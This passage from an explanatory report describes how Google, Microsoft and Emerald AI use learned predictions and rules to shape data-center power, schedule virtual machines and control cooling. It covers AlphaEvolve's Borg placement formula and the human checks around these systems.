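A limit that is too low would leave flexible jobs unfinished at the end of the day. Google therefore sets the day's limits to add up to the 97th percentile of predicted demand, based on the forecast errors of the previous 90 days. In the example, the two limits add up to 192 units. If that percentile lies 10% above the forecast, Google would raise the total to about 211. Google aims for a cluster to fall short on no more than about one day a month.

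If demand comes close to the limit two days in a row, the system stops shaping that cluster's load for a week so that the forecasts can adjust. It also sets the limit to the cluster's full capacity when there is too little data or spare capacity, which happens in about 10% of clusters on any given day. This fallback is much easier than in cooling, because without a special limit Borg starts jobs as usual. Radovanović and colleagues mention no person who approves the daily limits; automatic checks and a gradual rollout serve that purpose.

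When the forecast is uncertain, the margin loosens the limits and makes them less effective at cutting power. In one cluster on one day, the average limit was 18% above demand, and the system cut power by 8% for six hours. In another, the average limit was 33% above demand, and a similar cut lasted only three hours. A third cluster had so little flexible work that its power hardly changed.

For two months from February 12, 2021, Google randomly decided each day whether to shape each cluster's load, with equal odds. Averaged over the clusters of one campus, shaping lowered power use by 1% to 2% in the hours with the highest carbon intensity. The effect was small, but random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most of the cooling results.

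The effect on emissions is smaller still. If the dirtiest period lasts six hours and the rest of the day is half as carbon-intensive, moving 1.5% of the power out of those six hours would cut the day's emissions by about 0.3%. Radovanović and colleagues don't give a figure for carbon saved, and they acknowledge that calculating it is harder than multiplying power by carbon intensity. The system uses the grid's average intensity, but the effect on the climate depends on which power station produces more or less when the load moves. On a windy night, the average can be low while a gas plant supplies any extra demand.

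Google also found that when it allowed larger and longer drops in capacity, some jobs moved to other clusters instead of waiting. This reduced the day's work in the shaped cluster, and the emissions from the moved jobs could be higher or lower depending on where they ran.

### More servers than the power supply could feed

Microsoft had unused power in its data centers because servers rarely all draw their full rated power at once. An operator who installs extra servers to use that power needs power capping, which slows servers down before a circuit breaker trips.

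Kumbhare, Azimi and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms*, note that Facebook fitted 8% more into its data centers this way. Facebook could choose which servers to slow because it knew what ran on each one. A public cloud operator has a harder task because it doesn't look inside its customers' virtual machines. One server may run both a shop's website and an overnight calculation, and slowing the whole server harms both.

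The learned part of Microsoft's system makes two predictions when a customer requests a virtual machine:

- **Whether people will be waiting for its responses.** Workloads that serve people usually have a daily rhythm, busy by day and quiet at night. An algorithm looks for this pattern in past processor use and labels old virtual machines as user-facing or not. A random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) learns from these labels to classify new ones.
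- **How heavily it will use its processors.** A second model predicts the 95th-percentile use in one of four ranges.

If either model has low confidence, the scheduler assumes the worst case, a user-facing machine that uses all its cores. It then spreads the predicted power use evenly and tries to give every server a mix of urgent and less urgent work.

The capping works without machine learning. The servers in a chassis share power supplies, and a manager program reads their power draw every 200 milliseconds. When the draw gets close to the chassis budget, a controller on each server that is over its share halves the speed of the cores running less urgent virtual machines. The controller then raises the speed gradually, as far as the budget allows, and lifts the cap after about 30 seconds. If slowing those cores doesn't reduce power enough, the hardware slows every core on the server, usually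 within two seconds, regardless of the predictions.

A wrong prediction therefore mainly changes which workloads are slowed. The hardware backup still keeps the breaker from tripping, as long as it works and the engineers set sensible power budgets.

The classifier recognizes 99% of user-facing machines, but about 22% of the machines it classifies as less urgent carry the user-facing label, and these would be slowed along with the rest. Some of these may not have run long enough to show a daily pattern. Microsoft treats such machines as user-facing to be cautious, so the real harm is probably lower.

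In a test on one server, half the cores ran a transaction service and half ran a batch job, with power capped at 230 W. Slowing the whole server made the service's 95th-percentile response time 18% longer. Slowing only the batch job left the service almost unaffected, but the batch job took 28% longer. With a 210 W cap, slowing only the batch job wasn't enough to protect the service, and the hardware backup was triggered.

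Placement mattered just as much. Kumbhare and colleagues ran 12 servers, which could together draw 3,720 W, on a budget of 2,450 W. The service kept its normal speed when each server ran both the service and batch jobs. When the two ran on separate servers, the selective method protected the service no better than slowing everything. Each server had to stay within an equal share of the budget, and a server running only the service had no other work to slow.

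### How many servers to add

Microsoft's method chooses a power budget by going through past power readings from the highest down. In the paper's example, the three highest of 10,000 readings are 2,900, 2,850 and 2,850 W, so a budget of 2,840 W would have caused three capping events, a rate of 0.03%. The method keeps lowering the budget until it breaks a limit people have set on how often, and how far, each kind of machine may be slowed. It then adds a buffer, 10% in this case.

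| Method | Reduction in the power budget | Estimated saving at a 128 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing whole servers, no predictions | 6.2% | $79.4 million |
| Predictions, with all outside customers' machines treated as urgent and never slowed | 8.4% | $107.5 million |
| Predictions for all machines, user-facing ones never slowed | 11.0% | $140.8 million |
| Predictions for all machines, user-facing ones slowed slightly and rarely | 12.1% | $154.9 million |

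These savings are calculated from 2018 power readings and 2019 workloads, not measured by Microsoft. The calculations assume that the site has enough floor space, cooling and networking for the extra servers. The method without predictions achieves about half of the best result. Treating all paying customers alike loses much of the gain from predictions, so the size of that gain depends partly on a commercial decision.

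By the time of the paper, the capping controller and the prediction models were running in production, where the results were messier than in the tests. Some of Microsoft's own teams objected to slowing even their less urgent machines, so the engineers added a priority list under which test machines are slowed first. Other teams preferred to lose a machine altogether, because their services could handle a missing machine better than an unpredictably slow one.

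### Cutting load when a utility asks

Google's carbon system and Microsoft's capping both respond to limits inside the company, whereas demand-response agreements respond to limits on the grid. In these agreements, a customer promises a utility to use less electricity at certain times. Utilities have long had them with factories. They now want them with data centers because a grid with plenty of power for most of the year may still run short on the hottest afternoons or coldest evenings.

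Google announced in March 2026 that its long-term energy contracts with US utilities included 1 GW of demand response. Terrell's *Google Signs Deal for Demand Response Capacity for Data Centers* explains that Google will limit or shift some of its machine-learning work when necessary. CNA's *Google expands utility deals to curb data‑center power use during peak demand* lists the five utilities: Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy.

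The 1 GW is the amount that Google has made available for reduction, not a measured result. Terrell gives no figures for how many hours a year the utilities may ask for cuts, how quickly Google must respond or what it owes if it doesn't. He doesn't mention whether software or a person decides which jobs to hold back. He acknowledges that only certain sites can offer such reductions, and that each has limits.

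Google's head of data-center energy also told Lutz (2026, *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM*) that paying other customers to shift their electricity use is often faster and more cost-effective than cutting Google's own computing. PJM runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. A virtual power plant combines reductions from many customers so that a grid operator can treat them as a power station. In October, Knox (2026, *Google signs deal with Voltus*) reported plans for a 1-GW virtual power plant, as large as all of Google's demand-response commitments from March.

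### Emerald AI's trial in Phoenix

The startup Emerald AI sells software called Conductor that reduces the power of AI clusters on request. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Conductor on 256 Nvidia A100 processors in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. On two days in May 2025, when local electricity demand was near its peak, two utilities required a 25% power cut for three hours. The cluster had to make the cut over 15 minutes and, when the event ended, could not use more power than it had before.

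Each job had a tag showing how much slowing its owner would accept over three to six hours. "Flex 0" jobs could not be slowed at all, while jobs in the other three tiers could lose an average of up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their normal speed. Conductor could limit the processors' power, pause a job or give it fewer processors. One method slowed the most flexible jobs first, which affected the fewest jobs. Another spread the slowdown in proportion to what each job could tolerate, which kept average speed higher.

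Conductor chose among these options using a simulator that predicted how each job's power and speed would respond. The team had measured every job beforehand. The simulator's predictions of total power were typically off by 4.5%. Conductor met the utilities' targets on both days and kept every job within its allowance in all 33 of the trial's experiments.

Jobs could slow considerably and still stay within the allowance. In one of the four job mixes, jobs on 20 of the 32 machines could run at half speed, and a job running at that speed for three hours loses an hour and a half of work. Emerald AI and its partners chose the jobs and the tags, so the trial demonstrates that the software can divide up an agreed amount of slowing, but not how many paying customers would agree to it. Most of the jobs that served live requests were in the tier that Conductor did not slow.

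The team also measured only the power of the AI processors. The machines' other parts, the network and the cooling use power too, so the building's total would have fallen by less than 25%. At their typical rating of 400 W each, the 256 processors draw about 102 kW, a quarter of which is about 26 kW.

### London, Virginia and the next sites

Williams, Colangelo and colleagues addressed some of these weaknesses in a London trial in December 2025, reported in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026). They used 96 newer Nvidia processors in a 130 kW cluster and measured power at the rack as well as at each processor. Over five days, the British grid company National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent requests through a web portal, some without warning. Jobs started and finished at random, and Conductor had no schedule of them. It learned during the trial how different kinds of job responded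 to power limits.

In a re-enactment of a 2019 power failure, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In another test, a 40% cut took about a minute. Other requests were for cuts of 10% to 40% lasting two to ten hours. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, reports that the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance during a long reduction. Lower-priority jobs absorbed the cut, and the paper gives no comparable single figure for their performance.

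In the London trial, Conductor met all of its more than 200 power targets. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* and T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026) describe these as more than 200 grid events, but Williams and colleagues count 22 events, each with several targets. The new data center was just starting up, and the jobs were stand-ins for customers' work. The partners' description lists only training jobs, so the trial didn't test a service with people waiting for answers.

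During a winter peak in Virginia, a separate test in the United States moved 10% of a language model's traffic from a cluster there to one in Illinois. This reduces demand on the Virginia grid but increases it in Illinois, so it works only if the two grids aren't under strain at the same time.

The main benefit for the data center is an earlier connection. In Britain, a site with a "firm" connection may draw its full power at any time, and the grid company has to build enough capacity for that. A "non-firm" site can often connect sooner but may have to cut its use, even to zero and usually without payment, when the network is short of capacity. Software that can partially reduce power use quickly and reliably could make a non-firm connection more acceptable.

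The trials are continuing. NVIDIA mentions others in Chicago and Portland, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists a pilot with the utility Silicon Valley Power and a site in Manassas, Virginia. Emerald AI says it raised $150 million in August (Dina, 2026, *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*). In September it founded an alliance with Google and NVIDIA to promote flexible data centers (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*). But investors' interest doesn't show that the method works at full scale. The largest cut in London was about 52 kW, and Google has promised roughly 19,000 times as much. Utilities and data-center companies still lacked common operating guidelines in June (Trabish, 2026, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*).

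### Learned, rule-based and contractual decisions

Learned predictions are only part of each system. Most of the choices that determine how much harm a wrong prediction can do come from people or fixed formulas.

| System | Learned from data | Fixed rules and formulas | Set by people or contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's carbon-aware limits | Next day's load; power used at a given load | Optimization; week-long stop after repeated shortfalls | Prices of carbon and peak power; which jobs can wait; some sites' maximum power |
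| Microsoft's oversubscription | Which machines are user-facing; how busy they will be | Placement score; order of slowing; hardware backup | How often and how far machines may be slowed |
| Google's utility agreements | No details from Terrell | No details from Terrell | Load available for reduction |
| Emerald AI's Conductor | How each job's power and speed respond to limits | Methods for dividing the cut among jobs | Size, start and length of the cut; each job's priority |

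Conductor has the most moment-to-moment autonomy, since no operator approves its individual actions. But it doesn't determine when to act or how much power to save, and each job's tag limits what it may do to that job. All these systems adjust the computing load without controlling the cooling plant. Joint control of cooling and processor power came later, in liquid-cooled AI clusters.

### Approval of new servers and sites

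Forecasts can influence what a company builds even when the software doesn't make purchases. Google's carbon system runs separately from long-term planning, but its objective includes a price on peak power because lower peaks reduce the need for new capacity. At Microsoft, cutting the power budget by 12.1% instead of 6.2% would free about another 7.6 MW at a 128 MW site, which the company estimates would avoid $75.5 million of construction. The result depends on how well two models classify virtual machines.

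The papers by Radovanović et al. and Kumbhare et al. are about running existing data centers. Neither describes software that orders servers or commits money to a new site, or explains who approves such purchases, so we can't tell from them whether any cloud company has automated that approval.

Installing more servers is also harder to undo than an hourly limit. Azure had been putting 28 servers instead of 36 in each rack of a newer type that used more power, and planned to return to 36 once the capping system was in place. If the predictions later became less accurate, Microsoft could stop using them in a day, but the extra servers would still share the same power supply. Microsoft would then have to rely on the older method of slowing whole servers, under a load it had judged acceptable only with the predictions.

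## 2024 to 2026: scheduling rules found by language models, and schedulers that revise their predictions

By May 2024, Google was using a scoring formula written by language models to help Borg place jobs. In early 2024 it also added a model to Borg that repeatedly re-estimates how long each virtual machine will run. Both affect how Borg chooses among machines that have room for a job. The lifetime model makes new predictions while the scheduler is running, but the language models were used only beforehand, to write the formula.

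### How AlphaEvolve searches for code

The formula came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that an engineer has to supply a working program, with markers around the parts the system may change, and an evaluation program that gives any version one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It draws an earlier program from a database as the version to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
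2. It assembles a prompt containing these programs, their scores and instructions.
3. A language model answers with edits, each giving the lines to find and the lines to put in their place.
4. The software applies the edits and runs the evaluation program on the result.
5. It stores the new program in the database with its scores.

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote many candidate edits quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. The system can run candidates on small, easy tests first, so that only promising ones go on to tests that need more compute. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, so that the search explores more than one idea.

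Language models often propose code that looks sensible but doesn't work. AlphaEvolve can still use them because its evaluation step discards the failures, but this limits it to problems that a computer can score. The results are also only as good as the scoring. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, point out that a simulator or a recorded workload is a substitute for the real system, so a program can score well and still cost more or break a requirement once deployed.

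For Borg, Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve and started the search from the formula already in production. The evaluation program, a simulator of Google's data centers, tested each candidate on historical snapshots of jobs and machines. The team later measured how much each part of the system contributes, for example by removing the database of earlier attempts, but only on two mathematical problems, so it is unknown how much the evolutionary search helped with scheduling.

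### The published Borg rule

The winning formula is short enough to work out by hand:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

c is the number of CPUs the job needs divided by the number the machine has free, and m is the same fraction for memory. Borg favors the machine whose score is highest, meaning closest to zero. For a job that needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB of memory, four possible machines compare as follows.

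| Free before | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 CPUs, 160 GB | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | −2.20 | 36 CPUs, 144 GB |
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −3.00 | 4 CPUs, 16 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −4.00 | Nothing |
| 5 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 3.51 | −4.56 | 1 CPU, 48 GB |

The two ratios, m/c and c/m, penalize a mismatch. Their sum is lowest, at exactly 2, when the job would take the same share of the machine's free CPUs as of its free memory, leaving the ratio of free CPUs to free memory unchanged. The last machine in the table does badly because the job would take most of its free CPUs, leaving 48 GB of free memory but only one free CPU.

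The other part, c + m, is smaller on machines with more free capacity. This preference for emptier machines is the more surprising one, because packing methods often try to fill machines. A best-fit rule would choose the machine with exactly 4 CPUs and 16 GB free, which the job would fill completely, while the published formula ranks that machine third. Google has switched between the two approaches over the years. According to *Intelligent Load Balancing in Cloud Computer Systems* (2025), Borg originally scored machines with a variant of E-PVM, which is the opposite of best fit.

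Once one share is about 3.7 times the other, a machine with any amount of free space scores worse than every machine with equal shares, even one that the job would fill. A machine with a milder mismatch can still score higher than a well-matched one if it has more free space. For instance, a machine with 40 CPUs and 80 GB free scores −2.8, which beats the well-matched machine with 8 CPUs and 32 GB.

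The formula also finds the better placement in the earlier example of stranded resources, which had two machines, each with 16 cores and 64 GB, two compute-heavy jobs (8 cores, 8 GB) and two memory-heavy ones (4 cores, 32 GB). Suppose the first compute-heavy job goes to machine A. For the second, A scores −8.3 because the job would take all of A's remaining cores but only a seventh of its remaining memory. B scores −4.9, so the job goes there. The formula puts one job of each kind on each machine, whatever order the four jobs arrive in.

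Novikov and colleagues don't explain why this combination works. Favoring roomy machines probably helps because a machine with more space left can accept more mixes of later jobs. But it also leaves fewer machines completely empty for jobs that need a whole one. The formula suits the workloads and machines in Google's records, and it might work less well for a company with a different mix.

### The 0.7% claim

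Before using the formula, Google tested it in the simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used. This guards against a formula that works only because of quirks in the training snapshots. The new formula performed better than the one in production, and Google then rolled it out to the whole fleet.

By Google's own measurement, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. In a hypothetical fleet of a million identical servers, that would be equivalent to adding 7,000. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement from May of that year, reports that the formula had been in production for over a year.

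The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Novikov and colleagues say that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, but they don't describe how they made the measurements or give a margin of error. Ling, Worah and colleagues (2024), who work on the same scheduler, warn in *LAVA* that constant changes in jobs and capacity make it difficult to attribute an improvement to one change in the scheduler. They split the machines in a group into two halves and changed only one half. Novikov and colleagues don't mention such a comparison.

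### Why the formula can only rank machines

The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found available and able to run the job, so even a badly wrong formula can't send a job to a machine without enough memory. Borg's check is an action constraint, like the limits on a cooling controller's commands. Borg also weighs the formula's score alongside other objectives.

A bad formula could still waste capacity. If it put too many memory-heavy jobs on the same machine, they would use up the memory and leave processors idle, and this would happen across the fleet because the same formula runs everywhere. Google would then have to reject jobs or buy machines it would not otherwise need. The waste would build up gradually and show in the usage figures, so engineers would have time to react.

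Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network would choose the machine. Novikov and colleagues say that the formula performed better and was easier to read, debug, predict and deploy. For example, anyone who reads the formula can see that a job requesting no memory would cause a division by zero, and can add a check. Engineers would have to test a neural network on many cases to find the same kind of flaw, and they might still miss it.

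They don't name the reinforcement-learning system they compared it with. Google DeepMind (2023) had described using its game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero to optimize data centers. In a text reposted by AIPressRoom, DeepMind claims that AlphaZero could cut underused hardware by up to 19% in experimental trials on Borg. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.7%, because it is the best result rather than an average, and a share of underused hardware rather than of all hardware.

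Readable code also has limits as a safeguard. An engineer can calculate exactly what the formula will do with one job and one machine, but Google still depended on the simulator to predict how millions of such choices would affect a cluster over a month.

### The search system, the formula and the engineers

AlphaEvolve could rewrite the marked code in a test program as often as its computing budget allowed, and a simulator scored the results. It had no control over Google's machines, so a faulty candidate would only have wasted computing time.

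The formula influences an enormous number of placements without a person approving each one. But it can't rewrite itself or learn from errors, and it always gives the same score for the same figures.

The engineers held most of the authority because they chose which code the system could change, what the simulator measured and whether to deploy the result. The choice of measure matters as much as the decision to deploy. If a simulator rewarded recovered capacity but ignored empty machines, the search would select rules that left fewer machines empty in order to recover a little more capacity, and the engineers might not notice until there was no room for a large customer.

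Google has published little about how people reviewed the formula. For two other results in the same paper, a chip circuit and a piece of compiled code, Novikov and colleagues report that human experts checked the final version. For the Borg formula, they report only the held-out test and the measurements after the rollout. Someone at Google presumably reviewed the change to Borg, but Novikov and colleagues don't say who did or what the reviewers could reject.

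Later announcements give no new data on the Borg formula. In December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeated the 0.7% figure in the present tense. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2026), an update from May, calls the system a core component of Google's infrastructure and lists newer uses, including chip design, caches and the Spanner database, but doesn't mention the Borg formula. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), which announced the system's general release in July, doesn't mention the formula either. It quotes a customer, the software company JetBrains, as saying that its engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

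It isn't clear from these posts whether the 2024 formula is still in use or AlphaEvolve has since found a better one. The formula was based on past workloads and has terms for CPUs and memory but none for AI accelerators. If the mix of jobs has changed much since 2024, the gain from this fixed formula may no longer be 0.7%.

### Effect on Gemini training

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that generates its proposals. People therefore cite it in arguments about AI improving its own infrastructure. The target was a kernel, a small program that runs on Google's AI chips and multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. AlphaEvolve changed only the rule for choosing the tile size, so the kernel's mathematics stayed the same. The evaluation timed each candidate on real chips. Engineers collected a set of matrix shapes, used half for the search and kept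 the other half for testing. Novikov and colleagues report an average speedup of 23% for the kernel and a 1% cut in Gemini's total training time, which implies that the kernel took up roughly 5% of that time. They say the work took days instead of several months of engineering, but the blog post that announced AlphaEvolve gives the engineering time as weeks, so the saving is probably a loose estimate.

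### Why empty machines are valuable

The lifetime model deals with a different kind of waste in Google's cloud, where one small virtual machine that runs for months can keep an otherwise empty server occupied. A very large virtual machine may need a whole server to be free. Empty servers are also easy to update, and Google can switch them to a low-power mode or move them to another group.

Ling and colleagues found that 88% of virtual machines on Google's cloud last less than an hour, but the rest use 98% of the processor time. Placing the longer-lived machines well therefore matters far more than placing the short-lived ones.

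Microsoft's earlier Lifetime Alignment algorithm predicts each virtual machine's lifetime once, when the machine starts, much as the company's Resource Central service does, and groups machines that should end at about the same time. Prediction errors accumulate on each server. If the model has a 1% chance of mistaking a long-lived virtual machine for a short-lived one, a server that receives 70 supposedly short-lived machines has a better than even chance of holding at least one that will stay for months. Microsoft's own tests showed this sensitivity to errors, and the company put a more cautious variant into production.

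### Predicting the remaining lifetime again

Google's answer was to keep predicting. The model estimates

E(T − u | T > u)

where T is the virtual machine's total lifetime and u is how long it has run so far. In words, this is the average time left for virtual machines that have already lasted this long.

Suppose past records contain 100 similar virtual machines, of which 90 ran for one hour and 10 ran for 240 hours. Predicting the average lifetime, 24.9 hours, would be wrong for all of them. After two hours, only the long-running machines are left, and each has 238 hours remaining. In a real example from Google, the expected lifetime at the start is 0.2 days, but the expected time remaining is 4 days after one day of running and 10 days after a week.

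The model consists of 2,000 small decision trees. Its inputs include how long the virtual machine has been running, along with details such as its size and location. To train the model to use running time, Ling and colleagues turned each past virtual machine into several examples, taken an eighth of the way through its life, a quarter of the way and so on. The model identifies 70% of the virtual machines that last more than a week, and 99% of those it labels this way do last that long. Its predictions briefly get worse very early in a virtual machine's life, because a few minutes of running time is almost no help in predicting how long the machine will last. They become clearly better once it has completed about 40% of its life.

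### Three ways to use the predictions

Ling and colleagues designed three algorithms around the model. The first, NILAS, tries to put a new virtual machine (VM) on a server whose other VMs will run at least as long. It calculates how much longer the server would take to empty with the new VM on it, then sorts that delay into one of eleven bands.

For example, NILAS might have to place a virtual machine that should run for 5 hours on one of three servers with room for it. Server A should be empty in 6 hours, server B in 3 hours 50 minutes, and server C in 10 minutes. Placing the machine on A would not delay when A empties, so the penalty is 0. Placing it on B would keep B occupied for another 70 minutes, for a penalty of 2, and placing it on C would keep C occupied for another 4 hours 50 minutes, for a penalty of 6. NILAS picks A and lets C empty out.

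Now suppose that the last virtual machine on A is still running an hour after its first predicted end time. An algorithm that never revises its predictions would still treat A as about to become empty and keep long-running work off it. NILAS runs the model again, which now predicts that A will probably be busy for another 6 hours, so NILAS can place longer-running work there.

When a virtual machine runs longer than predicted, NILAS pushes back the time its server is expected to empty. The scheduler then places more long-running work there, which can push that time back further. The second algorithm, LAVA, avoids this by filling gaps with much shorter work. It sorts lifetimes into four classes, each ten times longer than the last: under 1 hour, 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. A new server first takes only virtual machines of its own class. Once it is more than 90% full, it takes only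 those of lower classes. If a server in the 10-to-100-hour class takes a virtual machine that is predicted to run for 8 hours but runs for 12, the error usually does no harm, because the server's original virtual machines will still be running.

When those original occupants have all left, LAVA lowers the server's class by one and fills the gaps with even shorter work. If the server is still occupied after its deadline, some prediction was wrong, and LAVA raises the class by one.

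LARS, the third, sets the order for moving virtual machines when Borg has to clear a server for maintenance or to free up space. It puts those with the longest remaining lifetime first, so some of the short-lived ones end before they need to be moved.

### Production and simulation results

Only NILAS runs in production. Google tested it on five groups of servers before using it across the fleet for one family of virtual machines.

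| Pilot | How Google compared | Change in share of servers that are empty |
|---|---|---|
| C2 family, first group | Half the servers against the other half | +2.3 points |
| C2, second group | Same | +2.7 points |
| C2, third group | Same | +9.2 points |
| C2, fourth group | Before and after | +4.9 points (95% range 0.5 to 9.2) |
| E2 family | Before and after | +6.1 points (95% range 1.9 to 10.0) |

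The split groups are better evidence because both halves had the same customers over the same weeks. Before-and-after comparisons are much less certain, even with a statistical estimate of what would have happened otherwise, as the wide ranges for the last two show. After the full rollout, the gain for that family of virtual machines was 4 points.

Ling and colleagues say that a one-percentage-point increase in the share of empty servers can be worth 1% of a cluster's capacity if the operator powers those servers down or uses them elsewhere. An empty server left on and unused saves much less.

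The approach also cuts stranded processors by about 3% and stranded memory by about 2% in production, according to the paper's abstract. These figures come from a single pilot group, and the true reductions there could plausibly have been as small as 0.5% and 0.2%.

To compare algorithms, they replayed seven weeks of records from 24 groups of servers. Microsoft's algorithm, which they rebuilt with Google's lifetime model, raised the share of empty servers by 5.0 percentage points. NILAS raised it by 6.1 and LAVA by 6.5. Most of the benefit in this test came from predicting lifetimes at all. Repeated prediction, which the paper emphasizes, added about another point, which is still valuable at Google's scale. With perfect predictions, NILAS reached 9.5 points and Microsoft's algorithm 7.5, so a more accurate model could improve both.

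The evidence for LARS is weaker. In one month's records, it reduced the number of moves by about 4.5%, from 36,307 to 34,655, but Ling and colleagues gave it the true lifetimes instead of the model's predictions. The reduction would probably be smaller with real predictions. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, October 2025) still described the results for LAVA and LARS as simulations.

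### Safeguards around the lifetime model

NILAS has a narrow role because Borg compares servers on one criterion at a time, in order of importance, and moves to the next only when there is a tie. NILAS comes second to last, just above the packing score, so a lifetime prediction can't override an earlier criterion such as spreading a customer's virtual machines across different parts of the building. LAVA would add its own criterion above NILAS and could choose servers that the old scheduler would never have picked. This difference may be one reason Google introduced NILAS first.

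Google also built the model into the Borg program. A separate prediction service would have run on machines that Borg manages, so if the service had failed and disrupted Borg, Borg might have been unable to restart it. Building the model in also made it fast, with a typical prediction taking 9 microseconds. Speed matters because a cluster gets between 10 and 100 placement requests a second, and each one can involve dozens of new predictions.

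Because the model is part of Borg, it goes through the same tests and gradual rollout as any other code change. Google required a model whose decisions engineers could explain, and it monitors how often the lifetime score decides a placement. In one early deployment, this monitoring helped engineers find that Borg was calling the model incorrectly. The project began in 2020 and reached production in 2024. Ling and colleagues say most of that time went into preparing it for production rather than developing the algorithms.

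The model needs retraining about once a month, because new kinds of work appear and old ones change. Ling and colleagues don't describe an automatic return to the older scoring if predictions suddenly get worse. To limit the damage, they rely on repeated prediction and the model's low rank among Borg's criteria. That seems reasonable for placement, where a mistake keeps a server occupied longer than necessary but rarely interrupts a customer. Moving virtual machines is riskier, and before Borg clears a server, another program has to approve moving every virtual machine on it.

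### Writing a rule or acting live

AlphaEvolve and the lifetime model need different kinds of supervision. Engineers could examine AlphaEvolve's Borg formula in full before deploying it. The lifetime model's future predictions depend on virtual machines that don't exist yet, so engineers can't check them in advance and instead limit how much the predictions can affect.

Some researchers build such limits into the search for a rule. *Vulcan* (2025) has the language model write only a function that assigns a value to each option. One task was to choose between ordinary virtual machines and "spot" ones, which can cost as little as one-eleventh as much, but which the cloud company can take back at any time. The leading hand-designed rule cost more than a simple greedy rule in 52% of the test cases. This is a good reason to tailor rules to local conditions, which language models make easier.

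Other researchers let language models plan placements live. *Koi* (2026), a study of computing fleets that run AI models across several clouds, tests several ways to do this. In the simplest, a language model gets a snapshot of the waiting jobs and free machines and writes a placement plan. In another, the model has tools to inspect the fleet and check a plan, but it can't change anything directly. Two more use an evolutionary search much like AlphaEvolve's, but they rewrite the placement code in every planning round, while the fleet is in use.

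These last two blur the distinction between writing a rule and acting live. The code may be readable, but an engineer would have only until the next round to review it. The researchers also had to limit each search to eight attempts or five minutes. One of Google's clusters receives 3,000 to 30,000 placement requests in five minutes, so a planner this slow could handle only a much smaller number of large placements.

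## 2025 to 2026: learned control of liquid cooling in AI clusters

Google's 2018 cooling controller and BCOOLER chose new settings every five minutes, which is too slow for a large AI cluster. Training a big model makes thousands of GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) follow the same sequence of steps, so they start and stop together. Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) describes every rack going from 20% to 100% load almost instantly when a job begins. Phaidra, which Jim Gao runs, sells software meant to handle these jumps.

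### Why coolant temperature is a late signal

In a liquid-cooled hall, the coolant distribution unit pumps coolant to the racks and back. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) describes temperature and flow sensors on each rack's branch of this loop, along with valves that regulate the flow. When the GPUs work harder, they first heat the cold plates and the liquid inside them. The hotter liquid then flows back to the distribution unit's heat exchanger, and the coolant returning to the racks becomes too warm. A PID controller that measures the supply temperature has no error to correct until this happens, and the extra cold water it requests takes time to arrive.

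Sample readings in an NVIDIA cluster manual (2025) illustrate the size of the jump in heat load. One rack takes in 71 liters of coolant a minute at 26.0 °C and returns it at 30.8 °C. If the coolant behaves like water, it carries away about 23 kW of heat. Another rack in the manual has a power budget of 135 kW. At the same flow, that much heat would warm the coolant by about 27 °C, so it would leave the rack at about 53 °C unless the pumps and valves responded.

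Phaidra (2026) puts the delay of ordinary PID control at three to five minutes. GPUs that get too hot in the meantime slow themselves down, which can hold up the rest of the job. Operators guard against this by keeping the coolant colder than it usually needs to be, which uses extra energy.

### Acting on the power reading

Phaidra's controller reads rack power, which registers a jump in load at once, and sends new setpoints to the coolant distribution unit before the heat has fully reached the coolant. Engineers call this feed-forward control because the controller responds to the cause of a temperature change before the temperature changes.

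The simplest version is a formula:

flow = rack power / (heat capacity of the coolant × allowed temperature rise)

If the cooling water is allowed to warm by 10 °C, a rack drawing 40 kW needs 57 liters a minute and one drawing 120 kW needs 172. An ordinary controller could increase the flow as soon as the power reading rises, without machine learning. A learned controller might do better by accounting for how quickly a particular pump responds or how much dirt has built up in the heat exchanger. Phaidra claims on its product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, that its software adapts to such changes in the equipment and to changing workloads.

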